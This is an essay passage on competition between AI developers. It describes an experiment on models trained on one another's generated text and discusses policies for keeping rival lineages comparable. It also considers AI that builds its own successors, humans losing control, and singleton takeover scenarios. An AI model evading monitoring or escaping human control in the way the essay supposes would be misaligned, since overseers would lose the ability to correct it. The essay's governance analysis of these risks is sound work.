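Hodel and West began with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its own part of the text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally among the models, and trained the models on them. They ran this cycle for ten rounds and repeated the experiment with a second family of models. In every round, they measured how well the models predicted original text not used for training.

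A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four performed best in both families. When Hodel and West used a larger model with 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the best group size over ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text improved the results and narrowed the differences between groups, but diversity still helped.

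Hodel and West suggest that text with little new information for the model that wrote it can still be useful to a model that learned from different data. The number of lineages therefore matters less than how much they differ, since sixteen identical models trained on the same data would have gained little from one another.

The models in the main experiment had about 125 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and learned from less than a million tokens. Hodel and West created diversity by dividing the data, whereas companies differ in model design, training methods and goals. Above all, they tested how well models preserve knowledge when they train on shared output, not whether one model can recognise another's dangerous behaviour or would report it.

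The hopeful argument depends on lineages growing equally fast, so that drift is slow, but having different weaknesses, so that they can usefully check one another. Two very different systems can attract customers equally well, but Purves and Turnbull's argument about trade-offs suggests that their advantages will rarely cancel out exactly. Developers that become more alike would be more likely to stay equal but less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

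### What to do with the time

A balance that lasted ten or twenty years could still be very useful, so one task would be to find out how long it is likely to continue. Cunningham and colleagues list data that developers could publish without much difficulty, including how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Regulators could use these figures to see whether feedback was approaching the point at which a lead can grow without limit, probably much earlier than they could from market shares.

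Governments could also try to keep rivals comparable. They could buy from at least two lineages, review mergers between developers and require advance notice when a developer starts to use a much stronger model internally. Hodel and West recommend that regulators measure how similar models are and subsidise specialised systems trained on less common data. Such systems would be more useful for mutual checks than another close copy of the leading model. Faster copying would keep capabilities closer together, but it would also spread dangerous abilities and shared faults, so policies that promote equality can conflict with safety.

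Developers would need the same years to make their systems more trustworthy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI that can build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control, which would make methods for securing and monitoring such AI more important. Several companies could work on these methods in parallel and test one another's results, but competition might instead lead them to spend the time making their systems more capable.

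International agreements may be easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win, because a country confident of a decisive lead has less reason to accept limits on its own systems. If so, the early years of a balance are the best time to negotiate, even if the balance lasts. But institutions may move too slowly to use those years. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulators, courts and democratic procedures could fall behind an acceleration, and that political elites might use a temporary rise in their power to capture the institutions meant to restrain them.

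Prolonging the balance can also be dangerous. Bostrom listed arms races among the problems that a good singleton could solve, along with extreme inequality and forms of competition that make the world worse for everyone. He also warned that a bad singleton would put all of civilisation at risk, with no flourishing rival left to overtake it or offer refuge. If rivalry between AI powers carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 50 years would be about 39 per cent. A longer balance is therefore safer only if people use the early years to reduce the danger in later years, or if the alternative is a worse singleton.
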